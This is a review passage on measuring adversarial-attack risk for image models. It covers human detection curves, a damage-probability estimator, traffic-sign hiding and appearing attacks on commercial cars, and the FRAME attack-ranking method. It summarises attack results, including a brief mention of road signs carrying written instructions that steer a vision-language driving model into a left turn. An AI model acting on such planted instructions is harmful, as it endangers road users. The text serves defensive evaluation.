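A gradual curve can describe a moderator who notices only changes above some limit, where the limit varies between inspections with the picture and with how alert the moderator is. $\Psi(\tau)$ is then the share of inspections in which the limit is at least $\tau$, and $P^{\text{dam}}$ is the attack success rate averaged over all the limits.

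The paper calls $\Psi$ the "detection probability function", which is confusing because the formula defines it as the probability of escaping detection. The curve should therefore fall as changes grow, but the paper suggests restricting it to "monotonic non-decreasing functions". An operator who followed that suggestion literally would count obvious alterations as the most dangerous, and a model that forced attackers to make larger changes could look riskier. The curve used in the paper's experiment does fall, so the error doesn't affect the results.

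### Measuring a detection curve

In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) asked 330 people whether photographs of birds had been adversarially altered. Participants almost always missed changes of 1 level, but noticed more than half of the changes of 4 levels and over 80% of those of 8 levels.

The curve for faces differs from the one for birds. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), volunteers looking for altered face photographs did no better than chance at 4 levels, but were right 60.8% of the time at 8 levels and 88.3% at 16. If guessing would give 50%, an accuracy of 60.8% means they actually saw the change only about 22% of the time. Using the bird curve for faces would therefore greatly understate the risk. Klemenc and Trittenbach recommend a separate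 curve for each application.

The people in such studies are also more alert than most moderators. In the bird survey, four of every five pictures were altered, and participants had seen examples beforehand. A moderator who meets one attack in several thousand uploads will probably miss more. If the four successful attacks in the five-input example had chances of escaping detection of 0.98, 0.85, 0.9 and 0.5, the estimate would rise from 0.42 to 0.65 with the same model and attacks.

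Collecting reliable human judgements takes care. *Hide and Seek* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) first used paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, but they called about half of the picture pairs different whether the two pictures were identical or had nothing in common, so the researchers switched to computer science students. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) sets out a more careful procedure, with tests for colour blindness, comprehension and attention. The study used it with 346 participants to test six attacks that have no limit on how much they change the pixels and are supposed to look natural, and none produced pictures that passed as unaltered. The AI model GPT-4o consistently flagged pictures from four of the six attacks, so it may serve as a cheap first screen but not as a replacement for people.

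A more basic difficulty is that the largest pixel change, the measure used in the neurocat experiment, may be a poor guide to visibility. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) compared four attacks, all limited to a pixel change of 16 levels. Participants picked out 84% of the pictures from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. These percentages show which attacks are more visible, but not how often people would notice them, because all 40 pictures were altered and participants had to choose exactly 20. The four rates therefore had to average about 50% however visible the changes were. When other participants judged a mix of altered and unaltered pictures one at a time, they flagged 42% of those from one of the two least visible attacks.

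Liu and colleagues tested 20 attacks using judgements from more than 1,500 questionnaires. Among attacks that add faint noise across the whole picture, the detection rate had a correlation of only 0.05 with the largest pixel change, but 0.78 with the total change over all pixels. This difference is partly due to the study's design, since about half of these attacks limited the change in any pixel to 8 levels and so hardly differed in their largest change. Still, an operator with a choice of measures should check which one predicts what the moderators notice.

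Some large changes are hard to spot without the original. One attack in the same study applied an Instagram colour filter, which alters almost every pixel. People noticed the change 98.6% of the time with the original beside it, but only 33% to 39% of the time without it. No curve based on pixel change alone could describe both this attack and faint noise. If attacks on one model tend to leave visible patterns and attacks on another don't, a shared curve will overstate the risk to the first model and understate the risk to the second.

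$P^{\text{dam}}$ also does not account for false alarms, whereas the a-DCF penalizes rejecting genuine users. A moderator who rejected everything would reduce $P^{\text{dam}}$ to zero. In the study by Liu and colleagues, people who had seen a few clean examples flagged 62.2% of altered pictures and 12.5% of clean ones, while people who had seen none flagged 67.9% and 23.7%. The second group would give a lower $P^{\text{dam}}$, but few operators would want a moderator who rejects almost a quarter of legitimate uploads.

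Human judgements may be irrelevant for an unattended face login, because nobody looks at the picture. The detector would instead be a liveness check or a fraud team that notices unusual payments. The fraud team's chance of noticing an attack has no obvious connection with how many pixels the attacker changed.

### Four classifiers and two budgets

Klemenc and Trittenbach tested their estimator on four CIFAR-10 classifiers, one with no special defence and three trained to resist attacks. They used 200 images and three attacks: projected gradient descent, a variant of it, and DeepFool, which looks for a small change that causes a wrong answer. They ran each attack with eight limits on the size of the change, for a total of 24 attack settings. The three robust models date from 2019 and 2020, so the experiment is useful for demonstrating the method but not for judging current models.

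The researchers had no human detector, so they computed the scores with a substitute curve, discussed below. The last two columns give ordinary attack success rates under two limits on how much the attack can change the input.

| Model | Estimated $P^{\text{dam}}$ | Success within 2 levels | Success within 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.76 | 70% | 100% |
| Engstrom-Robust | 0.44 | 16% | 48% |
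| Rice-Overfit | 0.43 | 20% | 42% |
| Carmon-Semi | 0.33 | 13% | 33% |

The budget determines which of the two middle models looks safer. Engstrom-Robust does better when attackers can change each pixel by at most 2 levels, and Rice-Overfit does better when the limit is 8. The first ranking suits a service whose moderators notice any change above 2 levels, and the second suits one whose moderators miss every change up to 8. Klemenc and Trittenbach conclude that picking any single budget is arbitrary. This is fair when nothing is known about the detector, but an operator who has measured a detection curve doesn't need to pick a single budget.

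They also tried ranking models by the smallest change that worked on any image, which put Rice-Overfit first. That measure depends on a single image and keeps falling as the sample grows, because a larger sample is more likely to include an unusually easy image.

The scores of 0.44 and 0.43 are too close to rank the two models. With a fixed detection curve, a score would change by 0.01 if the attacks on two of the 200 images went from certain to escape detection to certain to be detected. Carmon-Semi's lead is more convincing because attacks on it had the lowest success rate at every size of change. It would rank first under any falling detection curve applied equally to all four models.

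Model rankings often depend on the budget. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) ranked 20 CIFAR-10 models at ten budgets for the overall size of a change, and 17 of the models moved by at least five places. The paper also runs many attacks and keeps the smallest successful change for each image, but most of its attacks search for the smallest change directly instead of trying a series of limits.

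To avoid choosing a budget, Scionis and colleagues rank models by the area under a curve of accuracy against size of change. This gives every budget equal weight, which produces the same ranking as $P^{\text{dam}}$ under the assumption that the chance of escape falls in a straight line from 1 to 0. The line reaches zero at the largest change needed to fool the best model on the hardest image, which is unrelated to what a moderator can see. Scionis and colleagues advise users to consider which part of the curve matters for their application.

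### What "unbiased" covers

Klemenc and Trittenbach prove that their estimator is unbiased, meaning that the estimates from many random samples of images would average out to the true value, and consistent, meaning that a single estimate approaches the true value as its sample grows. The proof is short because the estimate is an ordinary sample average. The true value here is the probability of damage for the chosen attacks, given a correct detection curve, so the proof doesn't extend to attackers who use other attacks.

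A better attack would fool the model with smaller changes, or on inputs where the other attacks failed. Suppose a third attack in the five-input example fools the model on input 4 with a change of 3 levels, which has a 75% chance of escaping detection. The estimate then rises from 0.42 to 0.55. As long as larger changes are less likely to escape detection, the estimate is, in expectation, a lower bound on the probability of undetected damage from a stronger attacker, like the measured adversarial risk in the first section. A later section covers guarantees against untried attacks.

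The choice of software also affects the estimate. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, scored attacks by how close they came to the best result from all the attacks tested. One widely used attack scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one library and 26% in another. They attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss function. An operator who used the weaker version could get an estimate that was unbiased for that version but too low for the stronger one.

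Errors in the detection curve don't average out either. The paper's appendix sketches how to fit a curve to only 30 judgements, which takes little work but leaves a lot of room for error. If the true chance of escape in the five-input example were ten percentage points higher than the curve predicts at every size, the estimate would be eight points too low, since the error affects the 80% of inputs on which an attack succeeds. Testing more images would make the estimate more precise, but with the same curve and success rate, even a million images would leave the error at eight points. Correcting the curve requires more or better human judgements.

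The sample must also resemble the images attackers will use. An attacker who has to get one particular copyrighted photograph past the filter can't choose an easier one, so the average over such photographs describes the risk well. But someone who wants to upload any prohibited picture can pick the one that is easiest to disguise. In the five-input example, that attacker would choose input 1 and have a 90% chance of success, not 42%. Klemenc and Trittenbach make a similar point against the smallest-change measure, noting that attackers with unlimited images would probably find one that needs only a tiny change. The same objection applies to using their own average for such attackers.

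A smaller problem is that success is defined inconsistently. The printed algorithm requires the attack to change the model's answer, but the experiment counted any wrong answer as a success, including those the model gives without an attack. Each score in the table may therefore include ordinary errors.

### Scores without a detector

Researchers who compare models often have no access to moderators. For this case, Klemenc and Trittenbach build a substitute detection curve from the models themselves:

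$$\hat\Psi^{\text{avg}}(\tau) = 1 - \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\text{ASR}_j(\tau)$$

Here $J$ is the number of models, and $\text{ASR}_j(\tau)$ is the share of images on which a change of size $\tau$ or less fools model $j$. The imaginary detector misses a change of a given size about as often as the average model in the comparison withstands one. There is little reason to expect the same of people, because changes of up to 2 levels fooled the baseline model on 70% of images, yet people find changes that small very hard to see.

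The paper offers this version only for relative comparisons, though it labels the results as estimates of $P^{\text{dam}}$. The scores average about one half whatever the models are like, so a score of 0.33 can't be read as a 33% chance of damage.

To see why, put the smallest successful changes for all images and all models into one list, with infinity for any image on which every attack failed. The substitute curve gives each change a weight equal to the share of the list that is larger. A model's score is the average weight of its own changes. Now compare every entry in the list with every other. In any pair of unequal sizes, exactly one entry is smaller, and that entry gains one point. The points therefore add up to one for each pair, regardless of how large the changes are. With $n$ entries and no ties, the average score is

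$$\frac{1}{n^2}\cdot\frac{n(n-1)}{2} = \frac{n-1}{2n}$$

Four models and 200 images make 800 entries, so the average score should be 0.499. The published scores average (0.76 + 0.44 + 0.43 + 0.33) / 4 = 0.49. Ties earn no points and probably explain most of the small difference, because all images that a model misreads without any change can share a size of zero.

When a model is assessed alone, the list contains only its own 200 changes, and the model scores 0.4975 if there are no ties. The baseline and Carmon-Semi would both get this score, so an operator who tested a single model this way would learn nothing about its risk.

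The scores also depend on which other models are in the comparison. The three robust models average 0.40 in the published comparison, but without the baseline, the same three models would have to average close to 0.5. A developer could make a product's score look better by comparing it with weaker models.

The scores also don't depend on the absolute size of the changes. If attackers needed changes ten times as large on every image for every model, the order of the list and every score would stay the same. But a risk estimate based on a real detection curve would fall sharply, because many of the attacks would become obvious.

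The ranking is safer to use than the scores, but it can also depend on which models are compared. In *Ranks and Pseudo-Ranks*, Brunner, Konietschke and colleagues (2018) studied statistics that compare each group with a pool of all the groups, as the substitute curve does. In one of their examples, three groups tie at 0.5 when each makes up a third of the pool, but the third group ranks highest when the proportions are 8 to 1 to 3 and lowest when they are 3 to 8 to 1. Including several near-identical versions of one model in a comparison would shift the proportions in this way.

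Such reversals can happen only between models whose success curves cross. Carmon-Semi would stay ahead of the other three whichever models were added to the comparison. The order of Engstrom-Robust and Rice-Overfit could reverse if more undefended models were added, because these would fill the list with small changes and give more weight to the range in which Engstrom-Robust does better.

The index that Scionis and colleagues use has a related weakness, because it divides each model's area by the best result the compared models achieve between them on each image. They address this by publishing a fixed set of reference models, so that everyone who tests a new model uses the same comparison. The same remedy would make the substitute-curve scores comparable across studies, but it would not turn them into probabilities of damage. Estimating those probabilities requires measuring how often the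 real detector misses changes of each size.

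## Traffic sign recognition in commercial cars

A car's camera films a road sign for several seconds as the car approaches, and the car's software acts on the whole series of frames. Most tests of sign attacks score each frame separately and measure a model-level success rate, the share of frames in which the recognition model gives the output the attacker wants. To estimate risk, an operator needs the system-level success rate, the share of approaches in which the attack changes what the car does or what it shows the driver. Two studies led by Ningfei Wang at the University of California, Irvine, found large gaps between these rates.

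Both studies deal mainly with hiding attacks, in which a patch on a real sign stops the car from detecting the sign. In an appearing attack, the car detects a road sign in a poster that people would not mistake for one.

### Stop signs in a simulated car

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether three published hiding attacks (RP2, SIB and FTE) would make a car run a stop sign. They printed the attacked signs, filmed them outdoors from 45 metres down to 4 metres, and ran the video through the detectors that the attacks target to measure the detection rate for each five-metre stretch. They then drove a simulated car towards a stop sign and randomly discarded detections to match the measured rates. The simulated car had a tracker, which follows an object from frame to frame so that the car doesn't lose it whenever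 the detector misses a frame.

Across five pairings of attack and detector, the attacks hid the sign in 45% of frames on average, but the car still stopped in time in every run at 25, 30 and 35 mph. From 30 mph, it needed about 15 metres to brake. With the SIB attack on the sign, the YOLO v3 detector still found the sign in 90% of frames when the car was 15 to 20 metres away, so the tracker was already tracking the sign before the car had to start braking.

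The highest model-level rate, 71% for RP2 against the detector YOLO v2, is misleading for another reason. The score counts every missed frame as a success for the attacker, but YOLO v2 never detected even a clean stop sign from more than 20 metres away. A clean sign scored the same way would have a success rate of 66%, so RP2 added only about five percentage points.

Wang, Luo and colleagues traced the system-level failures to the way attack generators optimise a patch for many sizes of sign, all weighted equally. A sign's size in the picture is inversely proportional to its distance, so when a car approaches at a steady speed, the sign appears small for most of the approach and large only at the end. The number of frames at a given size is proportional to one over the size squared, so a sign is 50 pixels wide in four times as many frames as it is 100 pixels wide. The researchers' own method,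 SysAdv, uses these proportions and optimises only for the distances that matter, from the point where the detector first finds a sign to the last point where the car could still stop.

With both changes, the car ran the stop sign in an average of 72% of runs, up from zero, across six combinations of attack, detector and speed with ten runs each. The paper calls this an increase of around 70%, meaning percentage points. Either change alone raised the rate to only 20% or 28%. The model-level rate rose by about a third over the whole approach but more than doubled over the distances that matter.

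The violation rate of zero for the older attacks depends on the car's settings. When the researchers varied the tracker and the brakes, the original FTE attack at 35 mph caused violations in 18% of runs on average. The rate reached 50% with one tracker and gentle braking, but was always zero with hard braking. An older attack that uses a patterned T-shirt to hide pedestrians led to collisions in 47% of runs even without the SysAdv changes, and in 82% with them.

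The simulation may also make hiding a sign look harder than it is, because it discards each detection independently. One of the trackers drops an object after six missed frames in a row. A detector that misses 60% of frames independently would miss all of any given six consecutive frames only about 5% of the time. Real misses probably come in clusters, because the camera usually sees the patch from almost the same distance and angle in consecutive frames. Clustered misses would make the tracker lose the sign more often.

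### Four cars on a parking roof

All the SysAdv attacks were white-box attacks on a simulated car. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a study for the 2025 Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS), Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried black-box hiding attacks on four real cars. The cars were 2023 or 2024 models from popular brands, and the paper calls them C1 to C4 to conceal which model each result belongs to. C1 recognises stop signs, C3 and C4 recognise speed limit signs, and C2 recognises both, which makes five pairings of car and sign.

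The researchers tried three hiding attacks on each pairing: RP2, SIB and FTE, which had fooled models they were not built on in earlier physical tests. They made each attack separately on two surrogate models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, which gave 30 combinations, and ran each combination three times. The tests took place on sunny afternoons, with the cars driving towards the signs at 5 mph, the speed limit on the parking roof. An attack succeeded if the car's display failed to show the sign when the driver needed it: before the car passed a stop sign, or as it passed a speed limit sign.

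All the cars recognised the clean signs every time. The table shows how many combinations of surrogate, car and sign succeeded for each attack.

| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | C1, stop sign | C2, stop sign | C2, C3 and C4, speed limit sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 6 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 6 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 6 |

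Two of the 30 combinations (6.67%) succeeded, both in all three runs. The original papers had reported an average transfer success rate of 51.6%. The published rates for individual attacks were also a poor guide to which attack was the most dangerous. FTE had the highest published rate and had reportedly fooled one commercial car, but it failed in all ten combinations here. RP2 had the lowest published rate, but the version made on Faster R-CNN fooled C2 in all three runs.

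The drop from 51.6% to 6.67% combines several changes. The older figure mostly covers frames and research models, while the newer one covers whole approaches and commercial cars. The 6.67% also depends on the mix of tests, because 18 of the 30 combinations used speed limit signs. The rate is 17% for stop signs alone and 33% for stop signs on C2. The overall average describes neither C2, whose manufacturer has a problem, nor C4, whose manufacturer apparently does not.

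None of the original teams had released their code, so Wang, Xie and colleagues rebuilt the attacks. On the models used in the original papers, their versions did about as well as the originals or better. However, they made the patches for the car tests with different surrogate models, so the original teams might have been able to make stronger ones.

The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. This figure counts every car sold by five brands, but they tested only one model from each of four brands and listed a fifth to hide which four they used. The four tested brands account for between 19% and 30% of such sales, depending on which brand was not tested, and different models from one brand may not share a recognition system.

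Three runs per combination are also very few. By the same calculation as for the FaceSec zeros, no successes in three runs are compatible with a true rate of up to 63% at 95% confidence, and three successes with a rate as low as 37%. A single zero in the table is therefore weak evidence about that car, but the zeros are stronger evidence together. If the 28 failed combinations all had the same success rate and the runs were independent, 84 failures in a row would put that rate below 3.5%. Wang, Xie and colleagues add that no combination gave mixed results. This is good evidence against intermediate rates, because an attack with a true rate of 30% would give mixed results in 63% of sets of three. They could not easily do more runs, since 30 per combination would have taken at least ten hours per car and the light would have changed.

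An attack in these tests succeeded if the car's display did not show the sign. The driver could still look at the sign itself, so the probability that such a failure leads to a crash has to be estimated separately.

### Signs that stay in memory

While looking for the cause of the low success rate, Wang, Xie and colleagues found that most of the cars keep a detected sign in memory until they pass its location, which the researchers call spatial memorization. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, and took the sign away. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove past the spot where the sign had been. C2, C3 and C4 behaved in every trial as if the sign were still there, while C1 never did. An ordinary tracker would have dropped the sign from memory within about three seconds.

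Keeping a detected sign in memory is sensible for a display, because a new speed limit applies only once the car reaches the sign. It also means that an attacker who wants to hide a sign must keep the car from detecting it throughout the approach, since a single detection long enough to enter memory defeats the attack. One such detection is also all an attacker needs to make a false sign appear.

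Suppose an attack never works in the far half of the approach and always works in the near half, so its average model-level success rate is 50%. An attack meant to hide a sign would then fail every time, because the car stores the sign in the far half, while one meant to make a false sign appear would succeed every time, because the car stores the false sign in the near half.

### Deriving SysHA and SysAA

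Wang, Xie and colleagues used this reasoning to define two estimates of system-level success, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for appearing attacks. Testers can calculate both from model-level results, without buying a car.

Let $d$ be the distance over which the car can detect a clean sign, $v$ the car's speed, and $t$ the memory time, meaning how long the car must detect a sign before it stores it. The car travels $vt$ metres in that time, so the approach contains

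$$m = \frac{d}{vt}$$

memory segments, each of which gives the car one chance to store the sign. A hiding attack must succeed in every segment. If the segments are independent, the probability of this is the product of the success rates in all of them.

Testers usually measure success over fixed stretches of road instead, such as every five metres. With $n$ equal stretches, each contains $m/n$ memory segments. A stretch with success rate $f_i$ therefore contributes $f_i$ to the power $m/n$, and

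$$\text{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,m/n}$$

An appearing attack fails only if it fails in every segment. The probability of failure in one segment is $1 - f_i$, so the same steps give

$$\text{SysAA} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - f_i)^{\,m/n}$$

With a success rate of 50% everywhere and five memory segments, SysHA is 3% and SysAA is 97%.

If the approach contains at least one full memory segment, the average model-level rate lies between SysHA and SysAA. SysHA is the geometric mean of the rates, raised to the power $m$. A geometric mean never exceeds the ordinary average, and raising a number between 0 and 1 to a power of 1 or more cannot increase it. The same argument, applied to the failure rates, shows that SysAA is never below the average. Model-level tests therefore overstate the success of hiding attacks and understate that of appearing attacks on any car that fits these assumptions.

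Per-frame success rates can rank attacks in the wrong order. In white-box tests, the hiding version of SIB succeeded in 87% of frames, about three times the rate of the appearing version. But SysHA for the hiding version is only 45%, while SysAA for the appearing version is 88%. A developer who relied on the per-frame rates would protect the cars against the less dangerous attack.

### The RP2 figures at 30 mph

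The white-box results for RP2 against YOLO v2 illustrate the calculation. At 30 mph, or 13.4 metres per second, a car covers the 30-metre approach in 2.24 seconds. With a memory time of one second, the approach contains 2.24 memory segments, so each of the six stretches has an exponent of 2.24 / 6 = 0.37. Halving the memory time doubles the exponent to 0.75.

| Distance from the sign | Frames in which the sign was hidden | Contribution, one-second memory time | Contribution, half-second memory time |
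|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 41.8% | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| 5–10 m | 10.0% | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25–30 m | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Whole approach | 56.8% (average) | 15% (product) | 2.3% (product) |

RP2 looks fairly effective from its average of 56.8%, but its SysHA is 15% or 2.3%. The range from 5 to 10 metres lowers SysHA the most, because the detector found the sign in nine out of ten frames there.

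SysHA also compensates well for the earlier study's lack of a control. YOLO v2 cannot detect any stop sign beyond 20 metres, so the hiding rates in the last two stretches reflect the detector's short range and not the attack. These rates greatly raise the average but barely change the product, because they multiply it by about 1. A clean sign would have an average "hiding" rate of 50% over these 30 metres, not far below RP2's, but a SysHA of zero.

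The memory time is the weak point of this estimate. The experiment with the parked cars showed only that one second is enough, since the researchers didn't try anything shorter. If the memory time were a quarter of a second, SysHA for RP2 would be 0.05%. The paper's average over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph and memory times from 0.05 to 1 second is 6.6%. This figure depends heavily on the range chosen, so an operator who knows the memory time of a particular car should use that instead.

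### How much memory explains

Wang, Xie and colleagues suggest that spatial memorization may be a major reason the attacks failed on the cars. They tested the same three attacks on six research models that the attackers had not used, and found an average model-level rate of 39% but an average SysHA of 12.6%, which they regard as similar to the 6.67% on the real cars.

The similarity is weak evidence, because the 12.6% is for speeds of 25 to 35 mph and the cars drove at 5 mph. A slower car has more time to detect the sign. At 5 mph, a car passes through more than 13 memory segments in 30 metres even with a memory time of one second, and SysHA for the RP2 example falls to about 1 in 80,000. With the same memory time, it is about 11% at 25 mph and 20% at 35 mph. If the formula is right, hiding a sign on the parking roof was exceptionally hard, and the same patches might work better on a road.

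Both successful attacks were on C2, which has spatial memorization. Under the formula, three successes in three runs have at least a 5% chance only if the system-level success rate is at least 37%, which with 13 segments requires a success rate of about 93% in each segment. So either C2's stop sign detector was far more vulnerable to these two patches than the research models were on average, or the segments were not independent.

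An attack's successes in different segments were probably not independent. The patch, light and camera stay the same throughout an approach, so an attack that works in one segment is more likely to work in the next. Suppose the memory time makes each five-metre stretch in the RP2 table exactly one memory segment. If the stretches are independent, the attack succeeds in 0.65% of approaches. If the successes overlap as much as possible, the rate is 10%, the lowest rate in any single stretch, and if they overlap as little as possible, it is zero. The results on the cars, where each attack either always worked or never did, look more like strong dependence than independence.

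The formula also uses the share of hidden frames in a stretch as the probability that the car stores nothing there, although these are different quantities. If a camera takes 20 frames in a second and an attack hides the sign in 65% of them, the detector still finds the sign in about seven. Whether the car then stores it depends on a rule that only the manufacturer knows. The car almost certainly would if the rule required one detection, and almost certainly would not if it required 20 in a row.

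The most direct comparison is between C1 and C2, the two cars that recognise stop signs. If memory were the main obstacle, C1, which showed no spatial memorization, should have been easier to attack. But all six attacks failed on C1, while two succeeded on C2. Two cars are too few to show whether memory is the main obstacle, and two details of the experiments weaken this evidence against the researchers' explanation. The shortest gap in the memory experiment was 20 seconds, so C1 could still have a memory of several seconds, which would cover most of an approach at normal speed. The scoring also counted a stop sign attack as a failure if the sign appeared on the display at any time before the car passed it, so one brief detection could defeat an attack on C1 even without any memory.

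A simpler explanation is that most of the patches never transferred to the cars' models. FaceSec found that accessories made on the wrong surrogate seldom worked even on a single photograph, where memory plays no part. The parked-car experiment could separate the two explanations if a tester showed the attacked sign for one second at each of several distances and checked whether the car stored it. If the car stores it at every distance, the patch didn't transfer. If the car stores it at only one or two, the attack failed because of memorization. The paper reports no such test. Spatial memorization is therefore well documented in three cars, but it is a plausible but unproven explanation for the failures.

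### False signs on commercial cars

The formulas predict that appearing attacks do much better than hiding attacks on cars with spatial memorization. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang et al., 2025) tested appearing attacks on two commercial cars. The researchers used an image generator to make pictures that detectors classify as road signs. Only 21% of 121 participants thought that such a picture contained a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine sign. The researchers drove each car past a printed poster ten times per scenario, moving the car away between runs to clear its memory. In 97% of runs, the car's display showed a 5 km/h speed limit or a children-crossing sign that did not exist.

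This agrees with the prediction, but the posters also transferred unusually well. On a sunny day, the stop sign version fooled six detectors in 64% to 100% of frames, although the researchers had not used those detectors to make it. An attack that good would probably also succeed on a car with no memory. It would be better evidence if a weak attack of the appearing type fooled a car with memory but failed on one without it.

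A car may also display a false sign without braking. In a driving simulator, the posters made by Ma and colleagues caused an unnecessary stop in all ten runs, but the appearing version of SIB caused none, despite its SysAA of 88% in white-box tests and 64% in transfer tests. The simulated car detected SIB's false sign only at short range, too late to affect its driving. SysAA estimates the chance that a false sign enters memory at some point, so for a car that drives itself, the calculation should include only distances at which the car could still react.

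### Newer tests of hiding attacks and whole driving systems

In *AdROD*, another team (Wu, Guo et al., 2026) put a SysAdv patch on a stop sign on a private road and filmed it from an approaching vehicle. The patch had no effect between 20 and 12 metres. It hid the sign in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 metres, in all frames between 8 and 4 metres, and in 46% of frames closer than that. At 20 km/h, a car would take 1.4 seconds to get from 20 to 12 metres, which is longer than the one-second display that was enough for C2, C3 and C4. A patch designed to produce system-level effects would therefore probably fail on a car that memorises signs.

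In the same team's simulator, the car has no spatial memory, but it begins to stop once it has detected the sign in three frames within a short time, two of them consecutive. It stopped safely for a clean sign at every speed from 20 to 40 km/h. With the patch on the sign, it missed the stop more often at higher speeds, which is consistent with faster cars getting fewer chances to detect the sign. Wu and colleagues also tested a defence that keeps generating new variants of the detector, so that an attacker can't optimise a patch for the one in use. When run continuously, the defence cut the attack's average success rate in the outdoor test to 2.5%, and the simulated car missed no stops at any speed.

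Attacks on complete driving systems also often fool the recognition model without changing how the car drives. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) hid a stop sign pattern in a picture of a red camellia and printed the picture on the shirts of simulated pedestrians. One pedestrian standing by the road raised the number of stop signs the driving system reported from about 10 to 18 per run, but the car never stopped for them. The car did stop in 5 of 10 runs when two pedestrians, each wearing half the picture, walked along with it.

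However, the controls weaken this result. The same pair stopped the car in 3 of 10 runs when they wore the flower without the hidden pattern, and in 1 of 10 when they wore ordinary shirts. With ten runs each, these differences could easily be due to chance. The red flower alone may explain much of the effect, and an attacker could print one without an attack generator.

Other parts of a driving system can also override a misled model. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked three complete driving systems in simulation with printed patches. Some patches made a model give wrong steering commands, but the system's steering controller or a rule based on GPS position corrected them. Patches that made the car stop tended to work across systems, while patches that made it swerve had to be adapted to each one. The success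 rate of stopping attacks therefore shouldn't be used to estimate the risk of swerving.

Cars that use vision-language models, which process pictures and text together, are also vulnerable to signs that carry written instructions. In *CHAI* (2025), a sign that mixed English and Spanish led a model to choose a left turn. Such signs work because the model follows the words, so tests that only alter the appearance of genuine road signs would miss this attack.

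Much new work still tests classifiers on individual pictures. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a test with RP2 patches on a real 35 mph sign. Four ordinary classifiers each classified the same four photographs, taken from 0.76 to 4.58 metres away, and misread the sign in 10 of the 16 cases. A car at 30 mph crosses that range in 0.3 seconds, after the sign has been in view for much longer. Two papers on infrared attacks, *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) and *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026), report results for sign classifiers, not complete cars.

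These three papers include attacks that make a car misread one sign as another, such as a 30 km/h limit as 80. Neither SysHA nor SysAA covers this case. Wang, Xie and colleagues note that the effect of memory would depend on whether a later reading replaces an earlier one. If the car keeps its first reading, the attack has to work from far away, and photographs taken from less than five metres are almost useless for estimating the risk. If the last reading before the sign replaces the others, the close photographs are the relevant ones. The researchers did not determine which rule the commercial cars follow.

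## The FRAME method of ranking attack risks

The tests on commercial cars covered three attacks on two kinds of sign and still took dozens of drives across a parking roof. An operator concerned about many more kinds of attack can't test them all this way. It takes less work to score each attack using published results and what the operator already knows about the system. FRAME, a method published in 2025, does this with a questionnaire and a database of success rates from the research literature. It gives each attack a score from 0 to 10, and the operator deals with the highest-scoring attacks first.

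### Reasons to score attacks without running them

Some attacks are impractical to run. The recognition model may belong to a supplier who doesn't allow attacks on it, or the operator may still be choosing a product. Testing can also do harm. A poisoning attack, for instance, corrupts the data a model learns from, and few operators would try one on a live system. A rough ranking lets operators spend a limited testing budget on the attacks that seem most dangerous.

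Academic tests also tend to ignore the system around the model, even though an attacker who can break into the server that stores the face records doesn't need an adversarial example. Microsoft's *Best practices for AI security risk management* (2021) warned that relying too heavily on academic attack research oversimplifies the problem, and recommended looking at the whole life of a system, from development to deployment.

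### Expert weights and attack graphs

Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*, tried to include attacks on models in ordinary security assessment. They began with a severity score modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use for software flaws.

To decide how much weight each attribute of an attack should get, the FRAME researchers asked eight experts to compare attributes in pairs. A typical question was whether an attacker would find it harder to get data similar to the training data or to manipulate what a sensor records, and by how much on a nine-point scale. The researchers arranged the attributes in a hierarchy and had the experts compare only those on the same level, which kept the number of questions manageable. An expert whose answers contradicted one another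 had to revise them. Agreement between the experts was 0.75 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

The experts gave the most weight to what an attacker needs to know and have access to, and less to the attack's impact. The success rate, which most laboratory tests measure, had a fairly small influence on the ranking. The experts considered the model file the hardest to obtain and the sensor easy to access. The attacks ranked most severe therefore needed little access. They included decision-based attacks, in which the attacker sees only the system's final decision and adjusts the input accordingly, and transfer attacks built with data similar to the training data. Poisoning ranked low despite its impact, because the attacker must be able to change the training data.

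The second part of the method is an attack graph, a map of the steps an attacker could take to reach a goal in a particular computer network. Bitton and colleagues extended an existing program, MulVAL, to include steps such as querying a model or poisoning its training data. The risk of a path through the graph is the product of the likelihoods of its steps and the impact of reaching the goal.

In one example, a company has a public prediction service and a database of training data. On the first path, an attacker queries the service and runs a decision-based attack, with a likelihood of 0.6 and an impact of 0.33, so the risk is 0.6 × 0.33 = 0.20. On the second path, the attacker breaks into the web server (likelihood 0.71), then into the database (0.61), and then poisons the model (0.35), with an impact of 0.66. The risk is 0.71 × 0.61 × 0.35 × 0.66 = 0.10. The company should therefore address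 the decision-based attack first, even though poisoning would do more damage.

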